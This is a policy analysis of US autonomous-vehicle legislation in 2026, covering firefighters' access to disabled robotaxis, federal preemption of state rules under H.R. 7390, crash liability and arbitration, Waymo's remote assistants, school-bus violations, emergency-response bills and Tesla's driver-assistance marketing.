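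### A disabled robotaxi in front of a fire engine

Firefighters might need a steering wheel to move a disabled robotaxi, even though its passengers do not need one. If a robotaxi loses power across the entrance to a narrow street, it could block a fire engine. In an ordinary car, a firefighter could release the parking brake and steer while others pushed. The robotaxi has no steering wheel, and its parking brake may be on. FMVSS 135 requires a parking brake to stay engaged by mechanical means alone, and NHTSA would keep that rule. This prevents a car from rolling down a hill when the power fails, but it also prevents the crew from pushing the car away until someone releases the brake.

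Smith told senators that emergency crews should be able, with safeguards, to move an AV using built-in or supplemental manual controls. Robotaxis have already obstructed emergency scenes, and he doubts that the usual remedies are enough. Firefighters often wear bulky gloves that may keep them from using a phone, and they may not hear remote staff through the car's speakers at a noisy scene. They also may not have time to look up each company's instructions. NHTSA already keeps 636 separate emergency guides for electric vehicles.

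Smith also warns that proposed section 30130(c) of the SELF DRIVE Act could prohibit NHTSA from requiring even basic controls for moving a disabled robotaxi. He finds it unclear whether a state or city could still require them. A court might read the provision more narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence.

The industry's answer is training, written guides and remote staff. Zoox, for example, supported its application with first responder training material, an emergency response guide and a rescue sheet. These help most when the vehicle still has power and a connection, but Smith is worried about a large power cut, network failure or earthquake that disables many vehicles at once. Manual controls also pose a safety risk, because a passenger could use them by accident or on purpose. That is a good reason not to leave a working brake pedal at a passenger's feet, but a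 weaker objection to a small control behind a locked panel, which would fit Smith's request for safeguards.

### How much of this still needs Congress

NHTSA can remove the pedal requirement on its own. Smith points out that the agency can change its standards so that companies no longer need exemptions, and it has begun to do so. By the end of July, it had proposed or announced changes to seven of the eight standards covered by Zoox's exemption. It had not done so for the eighth, FMVSS 205 on glass, so Zoox might still need an exemption after NHTSA finishes the others.

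The best argument for a statute is NHTSA's slow pace. It asked for comments on the problem in 2019 and was still writing the rules in September 2026. If it finishes soon, the cap on exemptions will matter much less. If it takes several more years, a cap of 2,500 will limit Zoox and rule out any mass-market car without pedals. Only Congress can raise the cap or widen the testing exception, but NHTSA can already make exceptions to the "make inoperative" ban by regulation, as it has for people who adapt cars for disabled drivers.

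NHTSA also does not need a new law to require emergency controls for firefighters. It could propose a standard under the 1966 Act, unless the House bill becomes law and the courts interpret section 30130(c) the way Smith fears.

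## Preemption: what states could still do

If Congress stopped NHTSA from requiring emergency controls in robotaxis, a state might want to require them itself. Its power to do so would depend on the preemption clause of the SELF DRIVE Act. The clause plainly protects some state powers, such as setting insurance rules, but it is much less clear about licenses and suspensions, the main powers that states like California now use over robotaxi companies.

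### How federal law displaces state law

When a valid federal law conflicts with a state or local law, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives the federal law priority. Smith explained to senators that preemption can be express or implied. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute what states may not do. In implied preemption, a court infers that state law must give way, for one of these reasons:

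- Federal law covers a field so thoroughly that Congress seems to have left no room for the states.
- Nobody could obey both laws at once.
- A company could obey both, but the state law would frustrate the purpose of the federal one.

A federal rule can set a floor, which lets states add stricter requirements, or a ceiling, which limits how strict their requirements can be.

One section of the 1966 Act, titled *Relationship to other laws* in the United States Code, has examples of most of these. Suppose a federal standard requires cars to stop within 230 feet from a certain speed. A state may not require 200 feet or accept 260, because its standard for the same aspect of performance must be identical. This makes the federal rule both a floor and a ceiling. For police cars the state buys for its own use, the rule is only a floor, so the state may require 200 feet. If a car that stops in 230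 feet hits someone, the victim can still sue the manufacturer, because one of the Act's savings clauses preserves liability at common law, the law judges have built up case by case.

State rules must be identical to a federal standard only while that standard is in effect, so this requirement does not yet limit state rules on how well an automated driving system drives.

### Airbags and seat belts

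Courts have still disagreed about when a crash victim can sue. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), Alexis Geier, who was injured while driving a 1987 Honda Accord, argued that Honda should have equipped the car with an airbag. The federal standard, FMVSS 208, required a growing share of each manufacturer's new cars, starting at 10%, to have restraints that worked without any action by the occupant. Manufacturers could meet that requirement with either airbags or automatic seat belts.

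The Court agreed that the savings clause ruled out express preemption. But it held that implied preemption still applied, because a verdict for Geier would frustrate the purpose of the federal rule. The Department of Transportation had deliberately sought a mix of devices. It hoped companies would develop cheaper and safer ones, worried that airbags could injure children, and feared a public backlash if it required airbags in every car. A jury that held Honda liable for leaving out an airbag would in effect have imposed the requirement the department had rejected. Geier lost 5 to 4, as the Federalist Society notes.

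In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result from *Geier* and found no preemption. In 2002, another vehicle hit the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head on. Thanh Williamson, who was in a rear aisle seat that had only a lap belt, died, while two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. FMVSS 208 allowed either kind of belt in that seat, and the California courts had dismissed the family's suit because of *Geier*.

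All eight justices who took part disagreed with the California courts. The department had left this choice open in 1989 mainly because it thought requiring the better belt would not be worth the cost. It had no interest in a mix of devices. The federal government also told the Court that its rule did not block this suit, whereas it had argued that the suit in *Geier* would obstruct its aims.

Whether victims could sue therefore depended on why the department had given manufacturers a choice, and nobody could learn that from the standard alone. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* describes the 2011 ruling as trimming preemption. In the 11 years between the two decisions, a federal appeals court and state courts in Indiana and Massachusetts also read *Geier* as blocking seat belt suits.

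AVs could easily produce the same kind of dispute. Suppose a camera-only robotaxi hits a pedestrian at night, and the victim argues that the company should have added lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The company would cite *Geier* if NHTSA had left the choice of sensors open because it wanted companies to try different ones, while the victim would cite *Williamson* if NHTSA had merely thought lidar too expensive to require.

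### What H.R. 7390 would forbid and allow

The SELF DRIVE Act would add a paragraph on AVs to the same section of federal law. Sidley calls the preemption language "crucial", but the House Energy and Commerce Committee staff summary omits it. As introduced, the bill lacks the sentence that would insert the paragraph into existing law. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee responsible for the bill, supplied that sentence three days later in a proposed replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). The substitute also changes what states could do.

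| Subject | Bill as introduced | Bilirakis substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the market | If a manufacturer has developed a safety case, no state or city may prohibit it "in whole or in part" from making, selling or importing an ADS or a vehicle with one, or introducing it into interstate commerce | Same |
| Crash reports | No state or city may require manufacturers to report crashes that the federal database covers | Same, but the database covers more crashes |
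| Identical rules | States may enforce requirements identical to the federal ones on safety cases and the database | Same |
| Injury suits | Complying with those federal requirements does not remove common-law liability | Same |
| Powers left to states and cities | Traffic laws, vehicle registration, safety and emissions inspections, congestion management, insurance, generally applicable consumer protection laws, environmental laws | Adds dealer franchise laws, and authority over vehicle operation that is "unrelated" to the design, construction or performance of an ADS or a vehicle with one |
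| Sales and service | Any law on sale, distribution, repair or service | Only laws on relations between manufacturers, distributors and dealers |

*The preemption clause of H.R. 7390 in the two versions of February 2026.*

The most important difference from the 1966 Act is what triggers preemption. The Act preempts a state standard when NHTSA has written a federal one. The bill would preempt state restrictions once a company had written its own safety case, even if no official had read it. States would have no right to see the safety case, so they could not easily check whether their restrictions were preempted.

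Under the rule on crash reports, a state could still require reports of minor scrapes, hard braking and stalled robotaxis, but it would have to get its information on fatal crashes from the federal database. However, the U.S. House bill also lets states enforce requirements identical to the federal ones, which might allow a state to demand the same crash reports. The substitute adds every crash with a police report to the database, so the public would see more crashes there, but states could require fewer reports of their own.

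Smith listed twelve questions that the bill as introduced leaves open, and said there were more. One is who counts as a manufacturer. If courts read the word broadly, states could lose authority over many of the businesses that help develop and deploy AVs. Another is whether a state could make AV companies register so that people know where to serve a lawsuit, since a rule for AV companies alone may not be "generally applicable". Smith also asked what happens as vehicles age, since federal standards mostly apply to new ones. The bill does not say whether a state could make a company update its safety case over time.

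The introduced text contradicts itself on sales. It bars states from prohibiting the sale of an AV, but also protects any state law "relating to the sale" of one. The substitute largely fixes this by protecting only dealer laws, such as those that stop manufacturers from selling directly to the public.

Smith asked about emergency controls for firefighters. The bill would probably override a state law that kept vehicles without such controls off the market, because that law would prohibit the vehicles' sale "in part". The state's best chance would be to check for the controls in its safety inspections, which the bill protects.

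### A state licenses the software

A state might make each ADS pass a road test before driving without a human, and suspend its license after repeated violations. The state would call this licensing a driver, but the company would say the state is keeping its vehicle off the market despite a safety case.

The introduced text gives some support to both. It never mentions operating a vehicle, which is what a license allows, so the ban may not apply to licensing. But the list of protected powers includes vehicle registration and omits driver licensing, and a court could take the omission as deliberate. The substitute would weaken the state's position further, because a road test measures how well the ADS performs.

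A license that required only proof of insurance and a contact for the police would be much more likely to survive preemption. California's required test miles would therefore be at greater risk than most of the written assurances Texas asks for. California could keep its own safety case requirement without legal risk only if that requirement matched the federal one.

Smith also asks whether a state could require an attentive human driver to supervise every vehicle on public roads. The bill protects "traffic laws" without defining them, so a literal reading may allow such a requirement, which would end driverless service in that state. Judges would probably be reluctant to let one exception cancel the rest of the clause.

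### A state requires wheelchair-accessible robotaxis

If a state required one robotaxi in ten to have a wheelchair ramp, a company whose only model has no ramp would have to redesign it, buy other vehicles or stay out of the state. The company could argue that the requirement prohibits its vehicle in part. Neither version of the bill lists accessibility among the state powers it protects. The state might defend a rule covering every taxi company as a generally applicable consumer protection law, but a rule for robotaxis alone would not qualify.

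Smith told Senator Duckworth he was very concerned that preemption could block state accessibility rules even if Congress did not intend it to. States have good reason to want such rules, because a human driver can secure a passenger's wheelchair, and a robotaxi company may not replace that help unless a law requires it.

Rules about service would be less likely to be preempted than rules about vehicles. California charges five cents on each Uber and Lyft trip to help pay for accessible rides. A similar charge on robotaxi trips would probably survive because it wouldn't prohibit anything. A state might also be able to require accessible rides while letting companies use human drivers to provide them. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding accessibility to the list of protected state powers. Smith also suggests requiring safety cases to cover accessibility.

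### A city restricts where robotaxis run

Both versions of the bill protect the power of states and cities to manage congestion, so a city could close a crowded street to robotaxis on weekday evenings. But the bill would not give cities any power that their state has taken away. In Texas, for example, state law already stops cities from regulating how AVs operate.

A safety restriction would be harder to defend. If a city kept robotaxis away from schools in the afternoon because some have driven past stopped school buses, it could call this a traffic law, like a rule that keeps heavy trucks off a residential street. The company would reply that the city is regulating the performance of its software. A citywide ban would be even harder to justify as congestion management, especially on streets with little traffic.

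In *Written Testimony of Hilary Cain*, Cain (2026) complained to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, that companies face different regulations "on a street-by-street basis". The alliance supports the SELF DRIVE Act, but the bill's protection for congestion management would leave many such rules in place, which may disappoint carmakers.

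### A state suspends a fleet after a crash

If a robotaxi killed a cyclist, a state might still be able to order the company's whole fleet off the road until the company could explain the crash. The ban on market restrictions arguably would not apply, because the company had already introduced those vehicles into commerce. Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley, similarly read an earlier draft as possibly letting states regulate vehicles already in use (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

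But a robotaxi company often deploys its own vehicles and keeps adding more, so it could argue that the suspension stops it from introducing the next one. Smith sees the same problem with state ride-hailing rules. The state could instead try to cancel the fleet's registrations, since the bill protects the state's power over registration, but Smith asks whether it could use that power against an entire make or model.

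The Bilirakis substitute may weaken states' power to suspend or restrict autonomous vehicle operation, even though it adds to their protected powers. It protects authority over operation only when that authority is unrelated to design, construction or performance. A court could infer that the ban covers other laws on operation, because the exception would otherwise be unnecessary. Suspensions after crashes are nearly always about performance, as was the California order that barred Waymo from the state's freeways. If Congress wants states to keep this power, it should say so in the bill.

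### An injured pedestrian sues

Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a pedestrian who, unlike many passengers, has never agreed to arbitration. The pedestrian's lawsuit could almost certainly go ahead. Both versions of the bill preserve common-law liability for companies that comply with the safety case requirement, and holding a company liable for running a red light would not conflict with any federal policy.

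A suit over the company's design choices, such as the one about lidar, would be less certain. The savings clause in the bill resembles the one in the 1966 Act, which did not save Geier's case. Smith points out that the bill's clause refers to compliance with a provision that authorizes the Department of Transportation to write regulations, so only the department can comply with it. The clause also names only some parts of the law, so a court might infer that obeying the other parts does protect a company from liability.

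For example, suppose a disabled robotaxi traps a pedestrian, who later sues because firefighters had no controls to move it. The company could reply that it followed the bill's section on manual controls, which the new savings clause does not mention. The existing savings clause might not help the pedestrian, because it covers compliance with federal safety standards, and this section would be part of the statute itself rather than a safety standard. Congress could fix this by extending the savings clause to every requirement in the bill, although companies could still rely on *Geier*.

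### The argument for overriding the states

The argument for preemption is most convincing on equipment. If one state required a turquoise light on the roof of any car that is driving itself and another banned lights of that color, a carmaker could not legally sell the same car in both. Even rules that a single car could satisfy might add up to an expensive list of parts. Cain argues that fragmented rules keep companies from reaching the national scale that could lower prices. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* quotes a Honda representative who wants "a single national standard" for the same reason. *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) reports that Latta, the bill's sponsor, has argued for national safety standards that would override state restrictions.

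Supporters also say that vehicle design has always been a federal matter. Cain writes that Congress decades ago gave NHTSA the job of setting national vehicle safety rules. The supporters' claim is only partly right, because federal standards take priority only once NHTSA has written them, and the states have always decided who may drive.

The federal role will probably grow even without a new preemption clause. Smith notes that a badly maintained car or an unbelted passenger is not necessarily a defect under federal law, but an automated driving system (ADS) that starts a trip under either condition could be defective. NHTSA could then act on matters that used to concern only the states.

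Smith's main reply to the promise of certainty is that companies would get years of litigation instead. The history of the 1966 Act supports him. Its preemption clause is much shorter than H.R. 7390's, yet the Supreme Court was still working out its effects 45 years later. Supporters could answer that the law is already uncertain, since a company can challenge a state AV law today by claiming implied preemption. That is a good argument for a clearer clause, but the current versions are least clear about licenses and suspensions, where companies and states most need clarity.

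Smith also objects that the power to order unsafe vehicles and drivers off the road belongs to the states. Supporters can point out that NHTSA would keep its power to require recalls, and that the bill protects traffic law and registration. But a NHTSA investigation generally takes months, and a state can suspend a permit while it continues. If preemption removed the power to suspend permits, Congress would need to give NHTSA an equally fast power, which H.R. 7390 does not do.

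Smith's last objection is political. He compares local control to a boiler's steam valve. If a few communities can refuse AVs, he argues, public anger is less likely to build until it threatens the technology everywhere. He expects the industry to survive "a few modern-day Mackinac Islands", a reference to the Michigan resort that bans cars. He would advise communities against a ban, but thinks they are easier to persuade if they keep the option.

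This is a prediction, and local bans would have drawbacks, particularly for blind people who cannot drive themselves. But an example in Cain's testimony supports the prediction. In the 1970s, a federal safety rule led to cars that would not start until people fastened their seat belts. The public disliked them so much that Congress ended the requirement. Cain uses the episode to warn against forcing technology on people before they are ready. Preemption would not force anyone to ride in robotaxis, but it could force a city to accept them on its streets, and some residents might resent that just as much. Legis1 reports that the National Governors Association has also raised concerns about the loss of state authority.

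### Directing NHTSA without restricting the states

Smith would prefer that Congress direct and fund the Department of Transportation rather than restrict the states. He expects many states to defer happily to a federal regulator they trust, and others to fill in gaps. Dingell (2026), a Michigan Democrat, likewise calls in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* for NHTSA to have the "tools, resources, and authority" to oversee new technology. She also helped write an early draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, so supporting a stronger NHTSA does not mean opposing all preemption.

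This approach would still make vehicle standards more uniform over time. A state standard for some aspect of an ADS would stand until NHTSA finished its own standard for that aspect. The 1966 Act would then override the state standard if it was different. If NHTSA wrote a test for how an ADS responds to a stopped school bus, for example, states could no longer require a different test, but they could probably still punish a company whose robotaxis kept passing buses illegally.

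The plan's weakness is its reliance on NHTSA. Smith writes that the agency has routinely missed congressional deadlines and has about as many employees as one Amazon warehouse. Companies could wait years for each standard, and Congress might order the work without funding it. In the meantime, a state could continue to ban AVs. H.R. 7390 has the opposite problem, because companies would get relief from state restrictions long before the public got federal standards for driving performance.

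Congress could also immediately preempt state rules on vehicle equipment, where a national market matters most, and leave licenses and suspensions to the states until NHTSA has standards for driving performance. Carmakers that want to sell the same AV nationwide would get much of what they need. Robotaxi companies would gain less because they would still need state permits, but Waymo has grown quickly with those permits.

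## Liability, remote staff and emergencies: the conditions critics set

Most senators at the hearing liked the idea of federal rules for AVs, but senators from both parties wanted assurances first. They asked who would pay after a crash, who assists the cars remotely, why robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses, and what would happen to drivers' jobs. Congress could deal with much of this without deciding how far to override the states.

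### Who pays when nobody was driving

A person injured in an ordinary crash can sue the driver who caused it, and the driver's insurer usually pays, but if an AV caused the crash, the claim has to be against a company. Moreno asked Tesla and Waymo whether they would accept liability for a crash caused by a software or hardware error. According to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*, Moravy said Tesla "would take liability for that event", as a driver does after a mistake, and Peña answered "Likewise" for Waymo.

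Both answers leave room to argue about what counts as an error. If a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag and a van hits it from behind, injuring the passenger, the company could blame the van driver for following too closely and say its software worked as designed. To show otherwise, the passenger would need the company's data and probably an expert. Moravy's promise also covered only Tesla's autonomous system, so when a customer is using driver assistance, Tesla can still blame the human who should have been supervising.

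Congress could strengthen the promise by declaring that the company whose ADS is driving counts as the driver under injury law, as Smith believes it already does. A court would then ask whether the car drove as carefully as a person should, and the passenger wouldn't have to find a fault in the code.

### Arbitration clauses

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge or jury, often in secret. Critics call it forced when a company makes customers agree to it in advance, usually through terms that few of them read. Cantwell and Moreno both asked Peña about Waymo's arbitration clauses. He told each that the subject was outside his expertise and offered to follow up, according to a hearing transcript, *Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at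 Risk* quotes Cantwell's objection to applying a practice from games and apps to cars. She predicted that Congress would not accept it either.

The arbitration clauses bind customers but not bystanders. If a robotaxi runs a red light and injures its passenger and a cyclist, the cyclist can take the case to a jury, but the passenger may have to arbitrate. Smith notes that the victims of the 2019 Tesla crash could sue only because they were not Tesla customers. If they had been, the public might never have learned that Tesla had the crash data it said it did not have.

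States can do little about these arbitration clauses. Smith explains that the Supreme Court has interpreted the Federal Arbitration Act to override state laws that protect residents from them, including laws against making customers give up class actions. A savings clause that preserves injury suits therefore does much less for a passenger who has already agreed not to sue. Smith worries most about disabled passengers. A blind person who dislikes a robotaxi company's terms can't choose to drive instead. Discrimination is also hard to prove one private case at a time, because the evidence is often a pattern across many customers.

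Neither company defended arbitration at the hearing. It does have advantages for small disputes, such as one over a $40 cleaning fee, and Smith accepts that a trustworthy company might arbitrate if the process were voluntary, transparent and open to review. Congress has made a narrow exception before. In 2022 it let victims of sexual assault and harassment go to court despite an arbitration clause, in a bill that passed the House 335 to 97 and the Senate by voice vote. A similar rule for deaths and injuries in AVs would still let companies require arbitration for billing disputes. The Senate's failed draft of December 2018 included a temporary version of such a rule.

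### Insurers and trial lawyers

NAMIC, a trade group whose members write 53% of American car insurance, supports AVs and wants the federal government to set standards for vehicle design and safety performance. Its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), submitted for the hearing, also backs the AV Safety Data Act and its wider incident reporting. These positions do not fit Cruz's charge that some insurers resist national standards to protect their premiums.

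NAMIC objects to broad preemption and wants states to keep control of insurance, licensing, registration, road rules and liability law. It called the preemption text in a January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act vague and broad. Latta, the bill's sponsor, had said at the House hearing that he did not intend to upset state laws such as those on traffic and licensing, and NAMIC asked for text that would make this clear.

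Cruz is probably right that safer cars threaten the insurance business in the long run. If an insurer keeps 5% of each premium, it earns $100 on a $2,000 policy and $25 on a $500 one. A large robotaxi company may also decide to insure itself. NAMIC also has a commercial reason to want crash data, which its members would use to set prices. But Smith, who does not sell insurance, makes the same complaint about unclear preemption.

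In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, an opinion piece for the Washington Examiner, Carney (2026) argues that trial lawyers, who profit when people get hurt, are the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Trial lawyers would lose work if crashes fell, but they would also lose work if arbitration clauses kept victims out of court, and on that issue they and the victims have the same interest.

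A better argument against leaving everything to lawsuits is that they could make a safer technology more expensive than a dangerous one. Suppose 100 human drivers each injure someone, and their insurers pay $50,000 per injury, or $5 million in total. AVs then cut the injuries to 20, but juries award $1 million for each one against a rich company, or $20 million in total. The company would pay four times as much for a fifth of the injuries, which could slow the spread of AVs. Some of that difference, though, would arise because ordinary drivers have too little insurance to compensate the people they badly hurt. If awards became excessive, Congress could cap some kinds of damages without taking away the right to sue.

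### What remote assistants do

All seven companies that Markey asked about remote assistance use it in some form. A Waymo car that meets something ambiguous sends a question to a pool of staff, and an available agent answers it. The agent may check whether someone has left the car, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can accept or reject the suggestion and keeps control of the steering and brakes throughout. In its reply of 17 February, which Markey's office published, Waymo wrote that an answer takes seconds on average and that the car usually resolves its question before the agent responds.

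Waymo's figures make it very unlikely that people are secretly driving its cars. It had about 70 agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars that drove over 4 million miles a week. That is about 340 miles for every hour an agent works, far more than one person could drive. The figures don't show how often the cars need advice.

Two companies have given their remote staff some ability to move a car. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained agents in the United States prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company said it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort. They can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive at up to 10. Tesla therefore depends more on a fast and secure connection, but it did not tell Markey how long its signals take.

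| Company | Where the staff work | Can they drive the car? | One-way signal delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
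| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| May Mobility | United States | No | 100–140, and 500 at worst |

*Remote assistance at six of the seven companies Markey questioned, from their letters and his report.*

### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

Markey wrote to the companies the day before the hearing and questioned Peña there. Peña said that some of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines but could not say how many. Carscoops reports that Markey called this "completely unacceptable" because he sees it as a safety risk and thinks Americans should have the jobs. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* quotes his warning that staff abroad might have to intervene "in a split second". House Republican Buddy Carter also raised concerns, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi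 operations* (2026). Peña said that the assistants give guidance and never drive.

Waymo disclosed in its letter that about half of its agents are in the Philippines. They hold Philippine driver's licenses, must have clean driving records, and receive training on local US road rules. A separate team in the US handles crashes and talks to the police.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants overseas, and the only one where a large share of them had no US license. The report also treats the longer signal delay as a danger, but the distance adds only about a fifth of a second to a question and its answer, while the assistant may need several seconds to think. That delay would matter a great deal if the assistant were steering, but it matters much less when the assistant is advising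 a car that is driving itself.

A January 2026 mistake in Austin is better evidence of what can go wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. In his report, Markey asks whether the agent had a US license, but the agent was in Novi, Michigan.

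The case weakens the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore bad advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it can't easily check an assistant's answer when it requested help because its own software couldn't resolve the situation. Better training and a second opinion on school buses would address this more directly than moving every job to the United States. Location still matters because foreign law may apply to the data, and Smith told the committee that local officials want the assistants to be in the country.

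Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill to set standards for remote assistants' location, qualifications and signal delay, and to require reporting. The reporting is probably the most important part, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo said that competitors could learn too much from the figures. Congress could meet that objection by having companies report confidentially to NHTSA how many requests their cars send per 1,000 miles, how often the answers change what the car does, and how often they are wrong.

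### School buses in Austin

Waymo's trouble with school buses started before that mistake. NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2,000 vehicles after a news report of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Waymo updated its software in November. It issued a recall in December, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

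Waymo vehicles continued to pass Austin school buses illegally. Medill on the Hill, a student news service, put the Austin total at more than two dozen violations by the time of the hearing, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case on 25 March, while children were boarding. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

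Cruz, who supported a federal framework for the companies, called the incidents "obviously unacceptable" and asked Peña what Waymo had done about them. Peña said the company had changed its software and was collecting data with the Austin school district on different lighting patterns. He added that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. If that means 2,000 a week, two dozen failures over 20 weeks would be about one in 1,700 encounters. The true failure rate could be higher, because the two dozen failures were in Austin alone.

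Human drivers break this law too. Six vehicles passed the bus in the January case, and nobody at the hearing compared Waymo's violation rate with that of human drivers. But Waymo had known about the problem for months, and its cars share the same software, so one unsolved fault can recur across the whole fleet. A company can also keep its cars away from school bus routes at certain hours until it has a fix, which a city can't do with thousands of careless drivers.

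The Stay in Your Lane Act, a bill from Markey and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, would require manufacturers to define the roads and conditions in which their systems are safe, and would bar the vehicles from operating anywhere else. Much would depend on who checks the definition, since Waymo presumably believed that its cars could handle school buses. Smith mentioned a simpler measure that local officials want, the power to ticket AV companies for moving violations as they would any other driver.

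Senators also asked about a Waymo car that hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child came out from behind a parked SUV, and the car braked from 17 to about 6 miles per hour before hitting her. She had minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. Peña said Waymo's model showed that the car had reacted faster than an attentive human would have. That may well be true, but the comparison covers only reactions, and a cautious driver might have been passing the school more slowly.

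### Power cuts, traffic jams and fires

When a power outage in San Francisco overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in December 2025, the company's stopped cars added to the gridlock. Senator Schmitt asked about it at the hearing, and Peña said Waymo was updating its software and procedures for a regional outage, according to the Eno Center for Transportation.

Smith credits Waymo with publicly explaining what went wrong but objects to its describing the outage as an event of great magnitude. The outage affected one part of one city, where Waymo was operating a couple of thousand cars at most. An earthquake or a regional blackout would be far worse. If 1,000 cars needed help at once and each took one of Waymo's 70 agents a minute, the last car would wait about 14 minutes, even if the phone network still worked.

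Robotaxis have also driven into emergency scenes. Regan (2026) gives two examples in *Statement for the Record*, written on behalf of the transport unions' federation TTD. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Los Angeles failed to recognize road flares and took its passenger into an active fire scene. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car entered a firefighting scene in San Francisco, and firefighters broke its front window to stop it.

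On 4 July 2026, many Waymo cars sat idle on San Francisco's streets in heavy holiday traffic. Later that month Mayor Daniel Lurie backed a federal bill on the problem. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes his support as notable because he had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city.

### Mullin's emergency bill

Kevin Mullin, a Democrat who represents an area south of San Francisco, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes three main requirements. Companies would have to give emergency crews standardized instructions for dealing with their vehicles. A 24-hour hotline would connect the crews with the companies. Public officials could use "digital geofencing" to keep AVs out of a danger zone by drawing an electronic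 boundary around it.

For example, after a gas leak, a fire department could close six blocks on a map, and every robotaxi company's cars would route around them. Officers would not have to wave each car away or rely on it to recognize flares or hand signals. Firefighters would have to learn only one set of instructions, which would help with Smith's complaint that they have no time to look up each company's guide.

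Waymo supports the bill and already does much of what it would require. San Francisco's fire chief said many of the practices are already in place there. The bill would therefore help most in cities with less experience of autonomous vehicles and in dealing with companies less willing to cooperate.

The bill would help less in the emergencies that worry Smith most. A car that has lost its connection can't receive a new boundary, and a boundary doesn't move a car already stuck inside it. A hotline can also become overloaded for the same reason Waymo's assistants did. Congress could add a maximum response time, as California has, and require companies to show that they could staff the hotline during a blackout. Crews would still need a way to move a disabled car by hand.

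### Selling driver assistance as self-driving

Cantwell and Markey wanted a federal law to address how Tesla markets its driver assistance. Cantwell told the committee about Jeffrey Nissen, a motorcyclist from Stanwood, Washington, who died in April 2024 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit him. She said that no federal rule stopped Tesla from using the name Autopilot for a system that needed supervision, and that California had forced the company to change its marketing. Markey called the name Full Self-Driving misleading because that system also needed supervision.

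Cantwell cited a 2024 NHTSA report that linked Autopilot to hundreds of crashes, at least 13 of them fatal, and a count by safety advocates of 65 deaths linked to Tesla's automated technologies. These links do not prove that the technology caused the crashes, or that the name "Autopilot" did. But the name could lead a driver to believe that the car drives itself and to stop watching the road, and the driver may then be legally to blame for a crash.

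Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, quoted a warning from NHTSA's head that someone who drinks and then relies on hands-free mode is a drunk driver. Moravy replied that Tesla's system checks the driver's eyes and hands. Luján also wanted Tesla to act against devices that customers buy to defeat those checks. Monitoring is a good safeguard, but it would be needed less if customers understood from the start what they had bought.

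A statute could forbid companies to call a system self-driving if a human has to supervise it. Farrah's association could hardly object, since it insists that driver assistance is not autonomous driving, and its members suffer when the public blames AVs for Autopilot crashes. A law that covered only Levels 3 to 5 would not prevent this mislabeling, because it would not apply to supervised systems.

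### Jobs

Cruz said AVs would create jobs rather than endanger them. The industry and the unions based their positions on very different kinds of evidence.

| Position | Basis |
|---|---|
| Tesla expects 1,200 jobs a shift at first on its AV production line in Texas, and 5,000 at full production | A company forecast that does not subtract jobs lost elsewhere |
| Tesla's suppliers could add perhaps ten times as many | A rough guess by Moravy at the hearing |
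| Waymo brings hundreds of jobs to each city it serves | Waymo's account of its own operations, with no count of drivers displaced |
| TTD wants a qualified operator on every public transportation vehicle, and workforce plans wherever federal money buys automated ones | Past AV failures, the risk of emergencies on board and a 2022 policy brief from Carnegie Mellon University, with no estimate of jobs lost |

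*What the companies and the transport unions told Congress about work.*

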